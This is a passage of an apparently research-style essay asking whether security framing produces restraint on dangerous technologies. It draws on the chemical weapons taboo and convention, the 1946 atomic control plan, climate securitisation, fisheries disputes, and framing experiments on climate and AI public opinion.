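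The same specialists could not explain why almost nobody has used biological weapons, since the technical barriers for states seem low and deterrence seems weak. They suggested that a taboo may do more to prevent their use than people usually assume. Scholars have studied that possibility much more closely for chemical weapons.

### The chemical weapons taboo

At the Hague conference of 1899, governments adopted a declaration banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had made such shells. Delegates accepted it largely because they thought it unimportant. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the declaration had large consequences, because later negotiators could present each new ban as a restatement of an old one.

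The declaration did not prevent gas warfare. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915 and argued that gas was no crueller than shellfire. Both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. Afterwards the chemical industry and the armies' gas warfare departments, especially in Britain and the United States, spread frightening accounts of what gas could do to cities in order to win protective tariffs and departmental funding. Hardly anyone contradicted these accounts, because opponents of gas were telling similar stories to argue against it. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas was unusually easy to defend against for a new weapon.

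This was a threat argument, and it had an effect the lobbyists had not intended, because a public that feared gas wanted governments to ban it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on using gas, against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. That treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which also covered bacteriological warfare.

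The protocol banned only the use of the weapons in war, so countries could still develop, make and store them (NTI, *The INTENT Framework*, 2025). Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against any country that used it first. These reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first (Price, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, 1995).

Even this protocol failed in the US Senate. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society campaigned against it, and its supporters withdrew it in 1926 without a vote. Senator David Reed argued that gas was the humane choice. He said that in a war against what he called a "savage race", the treaty would force Americans to blow up or bayonet people whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm.

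#### Why armies mostly stopped using gas

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why armies did not use gas on the European battlefields of the Second World War, since each side could retaliate. Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence mattered but think it leaves too much unexplained. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. France did not use it in Indochina or Algeria. Low military value does not fully explain this restraint either, because armed forces have often judged gas useful.

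Price and Tannenwald argue instead that law and moral disapproval kept gas from becoming ordinary equipment. Armies prepared for gas warfare half-heartedly, and historians cite this lack of preparation as a standard reason they did not use gas. People also treated its use as crossing a special threshold. Fear of retaliation did not stop governments from bombing cities or sinking civilian ships, and Price and Tannenwald ask why it should have stopped them from using gas unless they already saw gas as different.

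Once armies had avoided gas for a while, people began citing that restraint as an argument against using it. Price found that in US Senate hearings on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons in the war, though nobody present knew why. The remark was true only of the battlefield, since the Nazis murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in the death camps. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price credited history more than treaties for the restraint. He said that people never got used to images of civilians choking on gas the way they got used to images of bombed cities.

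Price himself cites a rival explanation from Jeffrey Legro, who attributes the lack of preparation mainly to the organisational culture of armed forces. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against the Japanese and argues that a taboo loses much of its hold on individuals when it conflicts with another duty, such as saving one's own soldiers. The restraint therefore came close to failing in Price and Tannenwald's best case, and the war ended before an invasion of Japan could test whether it would last.

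The taboo also protected some people much better than others. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and claimed that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas and disease in China. Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. Germany in 1915 and Reed in 1926 had defended gas as humane, but neither Italy nor Iraq did so. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the rule had grown stronger, because violators now made excuses for breaking it instead of attacking it.

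Moral revulsion and the fear of retaliation had therefore helped keep gas out of most wars for about seventy years before 1993. But even with those exaggerated fears behind it, revulsion did not persuade governments to give up their stockpiles, or the American Senate to accept a ban on use until 1974.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Three changes made a fuller ban possible. Iraq's attacks showed that the weapons were spreading to countries that would use them. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, accepted inspections on its territory in the late 1980s. And the United States decided it did not need chemical weapons. In 1985, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile, though partly to make way for newer munitions. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush promised that the country would destroy all its chemical weapons and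 give up even the right to retaliate with them once a treaty took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Members may not develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, monitors the destruction and inspects commercial plants that make or use listed chemicals. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected member cannot refuse outright, but it may shield sensitive equipment. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century.

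The chemical industry could probably have blocked the treaty in Washington, since inspectors would visit private factories. Instead, its main American trade association helped design the inspection rules and lobbied for ratification. Because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, the association warned that staying out could cost American firms as much as $600 million a year in exports. Seventy years earlier, the chemists' professional society had helped defeat the Geneva Protocol. By the 1990s, companies had little to gain from making weapons and risked a great deal by being associated with them.

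#### What senators argued about in 1997

The Clinton administration put off a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996 because it expected to lose. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so the convention would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it.

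Both sides of the debate agreed that chemical weapons in hostile hands threatened Americans. Supporters said the United States was getting rid of its own weapons anyway, so the treaty would mainly affect other countries' weapons. They argued it would also give inspectors access to suspicious sites and make it harder for hostile states to buy ingredients. The Joint Chiefs and retired generals such as Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf supported the treaty.

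Opponents, led by Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria would stay out or cheat. Several former defence secretaries agreed. The opponents said that inspectors could not find small hidden stocks and might learn American companies' secrets. They also said that clauses on sharing technology could help the governments that senators were worried about. They thought the treaty would make the United States less careful without making it safer.

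Both sides thus accepted the threat argument, so it cannot explain how they voted. The no-need argument was largely settled too, because the country had already decided to give up its weapons. They still disagreed about the binding argument, which the administration worked hardest to address. Clinton promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, in writing that he would withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology. Lott then voted in favour.

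The Senate also attached 28 conditions. One called for stronger defences against chemical and biological attack, much as the Joint Chiefs had asked for safeguards in 1963. Another forbade inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, which made inspections of the United States less thorough than the ones senators wanted for other countries.

Revulsion helped in a less visible way, by removing one side of the old debate. After seventy years of disapproval, no senator in 1997 repeated Reed's argument that gas was humane, and the treaty's opponents insisted that they hated the weapons too. But revulsion did not resolve senators' doubts about whether Iraq would comply.

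These two treaties give the strategic-technology claim only qualified support. The United States gave up both kinds of weapon after concluding that it could manage without them, so it may no longer have seen them as a source of power. The Soviet Union did see biological weapons as a source of power, and signing a treaty did not restrain it. The biological case is hard to count for or against the strict claim. Biological weapons could cause a catastrophe, and the argument that best explains the American decision was not a security framing. But that argument came with warnings about epidemics and about cheap weapons spreading to other countries.

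The importance of security arguments varied by stage and by treaty. They mattered inside the executive branch in 1969 but hardly at all when the Senate approved the biological convention five years later. With the chemical convention in 1997, they mattered most in the Senate. This is probably because senators had less left to settle in 1974. The United States had already destroyed its biological weapons, and the treaty did not provide for inspections of American laboratories. In 1997 senators had to decide whether inspections would be worth having.

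### The stockpiles and the violations

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023. That completed the destruction of every stockpile the treaty's members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. No other comparable arsenal has been destroyed under international inspection, though the work finished more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline.

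Destroying declared stockpiles has not stopped governments from using chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and possibly more than a thousand. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or not taboo* that the attack had reinforced the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides in the war denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged.

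Chemical attacks do not always provoke such outrage. The American Legion (2013) points out that the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, when it could have responded as President Obama did to Syria. It also observes that the use of gas in Syria moved foreign governments to act after more than 100,000 other casualties there had not. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further sarin and chlorine attacks carried out after it joined the treaty. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators still thought the norm had survived, although the threatened strikes never took place and few of those responsible seemed likely to face trial.

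Carnegie Council's *The rise and fall and rise of chemical weapons* describes how chemical attacks returned in war, terrorism and assassination after some decades in which they were relatively rare. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, and in 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemical weapons there had become widespread. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments said that a toxin found in South American frogs had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. Russia denies all of these accusations.

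The chemical convention's members could not agree on a final document at their 2023 review, although the biological convention's members had agreed on one a few months earlier, as GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records. For the first time, Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council in November 2023. It remains a member of the chemical convention, and no other member has demanded a challenge inspection of its laboratories.

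## When has security framing failed to bring restraint, or worked against it?

Security arguments may have helped bring about the test ban and both weapons conventions, but successful cases cannot show whether such arguments are enough, so failures are more useful for answering that question. In 1946 the United States told the world that atomic weapons endangered everyone and proposed putting them under international control, but three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In 1988 scientists compared climate change to nuclear war, but emissions kept rising.

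### The plan to control atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson prepared the American position. It relied on consultants who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency.

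The consultants concluded that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and inspectors who only visited other people's plants would not know enough to recognise a threat. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the government published in March, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run all the dangerous plants. Cheating would be easier to identify, because a country that mined uranium on its own would be breaking the rules whatever it wanted the uranium for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain little and other countries would have time to respond. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

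As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the report, the scheme relied on transparency instead of immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Americans and the Soviets cooperated. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch thought it needed penalties. His version, presented on 14 June, promised violators swift and certain punishment and barred members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment. The Soviet Union usually had few allies on the Council, so the veto was its main protection there.

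Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The American order was just as unattractive to the Soviets. Foreigners would have taken over Soviet mines and surveyed Soviet industry while the Americans still had the bomb and knew how to make it.

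On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### A danger to humanity and a weapon for the nation

Baruch began with a humanity security framing. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission, in a speech introducing what Williams (2005) calls a revolutionary plan. But his government also treated the bomb as essential to the nation. In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to study their effect on warships. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. On 1 August he signed a law that stopped Americans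 from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, their wartime partner. Earlier that year, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the supporters of secrecy.

In August 1945, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

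Many people did support international control, at least in public. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". An official who expected Moscow to refuse could endorse international control at little risk. Truman's remark about the gun and his fear of atomic war were probably both sincere, but when he had to choose between the risks, he chose the one that left the United States armed. This outcome fits Nathan Sears's theory well, since the national framing prevailed in both Washington and Moscow.

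A realist, who explains world politics mainly by states' power and mutual distrust, would reply that the language made no difference. One government had to give up an advantage first, and neither could trust the other to follow. Even two leaders equally frightened for humanity would have faced that problem. The softer Acheson-Lilienthal version would probably have failed too, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and was unlikely to let an international agency own his uranium.

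The realist reply is convincing about this plan, but it goes too far if it means that rivals never accept limits. The same two countries signed the test ban in 1963, when they were far better armed and had nearly gone to war the year before. But the test ban required no foreign ownership and no inspectors. Two works that draw lessons for AI from 1946 stress how much Baruch was asking for. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Fear for humanity may therefore be enough to bring rivals to a modest agreement, but not to one that requires them to trust each other with their survival.

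### Why the bomb stayed

Rivalry explains the collapse in 1946 better than it explains why nuclear weapons outlasted the Cold War. The lock-in article offers two mechanisms for their persistence.

The first problem is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only once it is hard to control. By the time most people agreed that the bomb endangered humanity, governments had built alliances, armed forces and strategies around it.

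The second mechanism would operate even if everyone agreed about the danger. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but far more destructive if deterrence fails. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year. A president who serves for four years then faces a risk of about 4%, and enjoys the benefits of deterrence throughout. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each generation can make the same calculation and leave most of the expected harm to later ones. The article calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect rare, enormous disasters.

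The public can seemingly accept that a threat is real and deadly without feeling any urgency about it. The article cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers in the 1980s found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

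In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall (2007) poses a moral dilemma: if deterrence does not prevent wars, relying on it is foolish, and if it does, people alive now are protecting themselves in a way that harms those who will live after the war that eventually comes.

The second mechanism explains little about 1946, when hardly anyone had experience of deterrence and only one country had the bomb. "Lock-in" is also too strong a word for the size of the arsenals, which fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. But the governments that made those cuts kept enough weapons to deter each other, as one would expect from the article.

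Nuclear deterrence is itself defended on security grounds, so anyone who opposes it on humanity's behalf is competing with another claim about survival. A conference paper on the war in Ukraine, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025), argues that great-power competition obstructs efforts to make humanity secure because it makes nuclear use more likely. Lewis-Jones adds that states' attachment to a settled sense of who they are gets in the way of disarmament. A government may find it hard to stop being a nuclear power even when its military reasons for being one have weakened.

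### Climate change after Toronto

Climate change involves no arms race, so if an arms race was the only reason a humanity framing failed in 1946, that framing should have worked better for climate change.

Allan shows that scientists and officials disagreed for years before the 1988 Toronto conference about how frightening climate change was. In 1983 the economist Thomas Schelling argued in a National Academy of Sciences report that most rich countries could adapt, because people have always adjusted to changes in weather and climate. The Environmental Protection Agency was more worried. Its report that year said that people can adapt only to changes they see coming, and that unexpected ones could be catastrophic. The two sides had similar temperature estimates but disagreed about how far to trust human ingenuity.

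The Toronto statement agreed with the pessimists. Besides the comparison with nuclear war, it called rapid changes to the atmosphere "a major threat to international security" and warned of hunger, political instability and conflict. It recommended cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2005.

Governments accepted much of this language. That September Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the Royal Society that climate instability could greatly exceed what the natural world could cope with. A European Commission report quoted the Toronto warning at length, and by 1990 the Commission had committed to holding emissions steady until 2000. The climate convention of 1992 was much weaker than the Toronto target. Its stated aim was to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and keep change slow enough for ecosystems to adapt, but it did not require any country to cut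 emissions by 20%. In 2005 global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher than in 1988.

Allan's explanation is that people cannot easily sustain a sense of mortal danger when the worst consequences are decades away. He cites a warning that images of catastrophe lose credibility if the catastrophe does not arrive quickly. He doubts that more scientific facts would help, and suggests that campaigners describe a future in which the problem has been solved. This part of his argument is more tentative than his account of how climate change reached the agenda, because his detailed evidence stops in 1992 and he calls for more research on what happened next. Cost is an alternative explanation, since cutting fossil fuels was much more expensive than replacing CFCs. Sunstein's comparison of Montreal with Kyoto suggests that the expense would have mattered under any framing.

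#### The Security Council

In April 2007 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the council's first debate on climate change. Small island states, some of which could lose their territory to the sea, welcomed the debate. China objected that the subject belonged in bodies where every country has a seat, as did Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries.

The Council returned to the subject several times. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate-related risks a regular part of the United Nations' work on preventing conflict. More than 110 countries sponsored it and twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it and China abstained. India argued that the issue belonged under the climate convention, since rich countries had made promises there that they had not kept.

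*Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) describes the climate plans that the UN Security Council could not agree on as moderate. They covered research, reporting and peace operations, and none would have limited emissions. By bringing climate change to the Council, supporters put it before a body where five governments have a veto, and gave developing countries a reason to suspect that rich countries were changing the subject. The damage was probably small, because negotiations under the climate convention continued as before.

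### Emergency measures against terrorism

The same article compares how the United States, Britain and Australia treated terrorism and climate change in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks. For each issue, McDonald looks for leaders who called it a threat to survival, an audience that accepted this, and emergency measures.

McDonald finds all of them in the case of terrorism. President Bush's 2002 security strategy promised to use "every tool in our arsenal". Nearly 90% of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan in October 2001, although public support in Britain and Australia for the war in Iraq was less clear. The three governments went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq, expanded surveillance and restricted civil liberties. Bush's strategy mentioned climate change only briefly, and the main British and Australian defence papers of 2003 didn't mention it at all. No government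 proposed anything like an emergency measure on climate change. McDonald thinks such a measure might have been an international ban on fossil fuels, sanctions on heavy users, or an institution with the power to enforce climate commitments.

Part of McDonald's explanation is that terrorism and climate change are different kinds of problem. A terrorist attack happens at a known place and time, whereas a government can always say that a particular flood might have happened without climate change. Leaders also believed that their armies and police could deal with terrorism, while no country can stop climate change alone. But he gives special weight to ideology, because leaders' beliefs influenced which danger they presented as urgent and what they thought it would cost to act.

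The differences among the three governments partly fit their ideologies. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol and Australia's prime minister, John Howard, refused to ratify it, while Tony Blair's government in Britain ratified it in 2002. Yet Britain took no emergency measures on climate change either, so the difficulty of the problem must explain a good deal. None of the three governments seriously tried to frame climate change as a security issue in those years, so the comparison cannot show what that framing would have achieved if it had been accepted.

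Later polls come closer to a test. In a 2019 survey, Australians ranked climate change as the most serious threat to their country's interests, ahead of international terrorism, but McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government says it will act. Most Americans call climate change a major threat but rank it low among the issues they want the government to address. These people had accepted that there was a threat, but not what they would have to give up to reduce it.

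The measures against terrorism were also quite unlike restraint, because they gave governments more power and mostly burdened foreigners and Muslim minorities. A limit on fossil fuels, by contrast, requires most voters and several powerful industries to give something up. The response to terrorism therefore shows that security framing can produce fast and drastic action, but it is poor evidence that such framing would persuade a country to limit itself.

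#### Protecting a way of life

Opponents of climate policy can use security arguments too. McLaren and Corry identify an "inverted" climate security, which treats the response to climate change as the threat and a way of life that depends on fossil fuels as what is in danger. People who hold this view can justify extraordinary measures to protect that way of life. McLaren and Corry argue that it also encourages palliative measures.

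One such measure could be spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which would cool the planet without anyone burning less coal. The lock-in article expects climate engineering to follow the same pattern as nuclear deterrence. The cooling would relieve a serious problem for as long as the spraying continued, and governments might feel free to keep emitting. If a war or a pandemic then interrupted the programme, temperatures could soar. A technology adopted as an emergency response to one danger could therefore become hard to give up.

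Defence ministries usually have more ordinary aims. McDonald describes their growing concern with flooded bases, fuel supplies and disaster relief, most of which is preparation for a warmer world. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's *Tracking climate securitization* (2023), which summarises a study of fifty national climate pledges and seventy defence publications, civil and defence ministries mean different things by climate security. The climate pledges commonly mention the human causes and physical effects of climate change, but rarely indirect consequences such as migration. Two ministries can therefore agree that climate change is a security issue while one plans to cut emissions and the other plans to protect its airfields.

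### Does security talk reduce cooperation over fish?

Proving that a security framing damages cooperation is harder than proving that it fails to help. *Conflicts and Challenges of Sustainable Fisheries Governance Cooperation* (2022) makes the stronger claim about fishing. Fish cross maritime borders, and the law of the sea leaves much of their protection to states' willingness to cooperate. The article argues that when governments start to treat a disputed sea as a security matter, they trust each other less and illegal fishing becomes a tactic in the wider dispute.

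The article's evidence comes from legal analysis and case studies in two regions. China and Japan signed a fisheries agreement in 1995, but made no real progress on cooperation in the East China Sea in 2014 and 2015, after Japan had bought islands that both countries claim. China and South Korea's agreement worked better until security disputes grew and the South Korean coast guard began arresting more Chinese boats. In the South China Sea, the article lists only one bilateral fishing agreement in force, between China and Vietnam.

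These cases are consistent with the argument but do not isolate the effect of framing. The article has no dataset and no measure of cooperation, and the countries it studies were in territorial disputes. A dispute over islands can make governments both talk about security and become less willing to share fish, even if the talk itself has no effect. Hakai Magazine describes a dataset that Jessica Spijkers and her colleagues built from English-language news reports. In that dataset, international fishing disputes rose from under a dozen a year in the 1970s to between 10 and 40 a year in the 2010s, and 43% of those since 2000 were among Asian countries. But the dataset does not record how governments described the disputes, and some of the increase may reflect wider news coverage. A proper test would compare similar disputes in which governments did and did not use security language, preferably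 before and after they adopted it.

The fisheries article also includes a counterexample. Governments treated piracy off Somalia as a security threat and still worked together against it. They could do so because the pirates threatened all of them, whereas in the island disputes each government's security concern was the other government.

### Is acceptance enough?

Supporters of security framing could argue that these cases were not a fair test of it, because the audiences were not really convinced. Stalin was unconvinced and Truman only partly convinced, so the Baruch Plan mainly shows that a dramatic appeal from one government can fail to persuade others. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the appeal had worked.

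Climate change is better evidence that accepting a security framing is not enough to produce restraint. Leaders repeated the Toronto conference's warning, and much of the public later believed it, but neither group agreed to anything close to the cuts the conference had recommended. Acceptance has to be judged separately from restraint. If people who refuse to make sacrifices to avert a threat have not truly accepted it, as a defender could still insist, then no case could ever count as a security framing that convinced its audience but failed to produce restraint.

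## Does security language win more public support than health or environmental language?

Survey researchers can test on a small scale how people respond to an issue with and without security language, which historians cannot do for the Toronto conference and its comparison to nuclear war. In the many experiments on climate change, security language has no consistent advantage with the public. Researchers have also run a few experiments on AI, but none seems to have tested security language directly against health or environmental language.

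### How a framing experiment works

Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment means the groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure, used in three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some people read a short message about AI and bias, which they had to keep on the screen for at least 30 seconds. A control group went straight to the questions. The researchers combined related answers into scores out of 100 and compared each group's scores with the control group's.

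An experiment with 350 people in each group can easily miss a small effect. If about half of each group supports a policy, support has to differ by roughly seven percentage points before researchers can be fairly confident that the difference isn't due to chance.

### Climate change

Myers and colleagues (2012) came closest to testing the question directly. In December 2010 they gave 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change, each about 610 words long with the same structure. The articles stressed the environment (376 readers), health (400) or national security (351). Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry, and the researchers counted the clicks.

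The health article produced the most hope and the security article the least, although these differences were only marginally significant. The security article also produced the most anger. The researchers had sorted people into six groups, from "Alarmed" to "Dismissive", and the two most sceptical groups, which lean conservative, reacted most angrily to the security version. This was surprising because campaigners had assumed that security was the way to reach conservatives. One of the sentences that angered them most reported the Pentagon's view that global warming was a key issue for national security. Myers and colleagues suggest that these readers may have felt the article was using a value they cared about to sell them an issue they dismissed.

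The health article's advantage may have come more from the remedy it proposed than from its focus on health. One sentence proposed redesigning towns so that people could walk and cycle more, and 57% of the article's readers responded hopefully to it. A security article with an equally pleasant remedy might have done better. Anger is also hard to interpret, because the Alarmed were angriest at the security article too, and the researchers expected anger in that group to encourage action.

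*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two later experiments that measured support for policy, with 1,664 Americans in total. The messages justified cutting emissions as a way to reduce climate risk, benefit the economy, strengthen communities or improve health. None of the three alternatives to the climate-risk message had a statistically significant effect on support for climate policy or willingness to act personally, even among sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath concede that they may have missed a real effect, but they think people have already heard so much about climate change that one more text changes little. They did not test a security message.

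Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, tested a security message alongside messages about human rights and the environment. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, though the results varied somewhat by party and ideology. In another online experiment, with 1,155 people, Democrats supported climate policy more after a security message than after a health message, which counts against a general advantage for health messages.

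Pooling studies does not settle which kind of message wins more support. *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication* (Li and Su, 2018) pooled 26 comparisons from ten studies. It found that environmental, economic and moral messages had small to medium effects on people's engagement with climate change, while health messages had almost no effect. But *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* (Dasandi and colleagues, 2022) found in an experiment that both health and environmental messages raised support for climate policies. It also found that messages describing an opportunity worked better than messages describing a threat. This is a problem for security arguments, which nearly always describe a threat.

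"National security" can also refer to several different arguments. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) compared three of them and found that the energy dependence argument had the strongest effect. A voter can want a country to depend less on foreign fuel without worrying about the climate.

The messenger also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. *Do Source cues or frames matter?* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) found that attributing a message to the US military generally weakened the belief that humans cause climate change, among both Democrats and Republicans. The Environmental Protection Agency was a more effective source. Other researchers, however, have found that conservatives become more concerned when members of the armed forces present climate change as a security problem.

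### Experiments on AI

The nearest comparison for AI is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues. They work for two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society and for the campaign agency Blue State, and they openly want to mobilise the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, such as human extinction. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

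Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk ranked last overall.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them changed a reader's mind. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people, and the top one might appeal only to those who already agreed. A warning about weapons of mass destruction is also not quite a national security framing, because it need not mention a rival state. Finally, a compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

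Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because people cannot connect them to anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion about nuclear war, seems to be an exception. They argue that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, people who warned about nuclear weapons had an advantage that people who warn about AI lack.

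Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think these distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Campaigners can therefore probably raise both kinds of danger without distracting people from either. However, people can remain concerned about bias or misinformation without supporting limits on AI development.

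Other experiments tested a single argument. Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that telling people about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among those who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

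The one experiment on rivalry with China, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race between the two countries. Most of the messages barely changed people's preferences, but one produced a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The public has heard far more about competition with China since then, so a new experiment could turn out differently.

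### Which reasons do voters accept?

Polls cannot isolate the effect of a message as experiments can, but they cover more of the arguments that politicians use. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a proposal to test AI systems before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical treatment (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The table gives the percentage who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

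| Argument | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: prevent harm in advance, as with drugs and chemicals | 83 | 83 | 86 | 74 |
| For: companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84 | 86 | 84 | 79 |
| For: errors have already harmed thousands of people | 84 | 86 | 84 | 78 |
| For: AI treats some groups unfairly | 77 | 77 | 79 | 69 |
| Against: caution will hurt innovation | 60 | 65 | 57 | 53 |
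| Against: officials could insert their own bias | 69 | 73 | 69 | 59 |

After reading five arguments on each side, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. None of the arguments concerned national security. Republicans and Democrats found the comparison with drugs and chemicals about equally convincing, and that comparison is close to the reasoning behind the American ban on CFC aerosols. But everyone read the same arguments, so the survey cannot show which ones won support. Many people also evidently found both sides convincing.

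The proposal dealt with ordinary uses of AI, whereas *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, covered the most advanced systems. Across eight questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, for national security testing, to 78%. Republicans supported the security measures more than Democrats did, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favor of export controls. The questions differed in policy as well as language, so these figures don't show that security language is weaker.

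The same poll shows how much an answer can depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted the ban. The share was 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, although the ban was worded identically.

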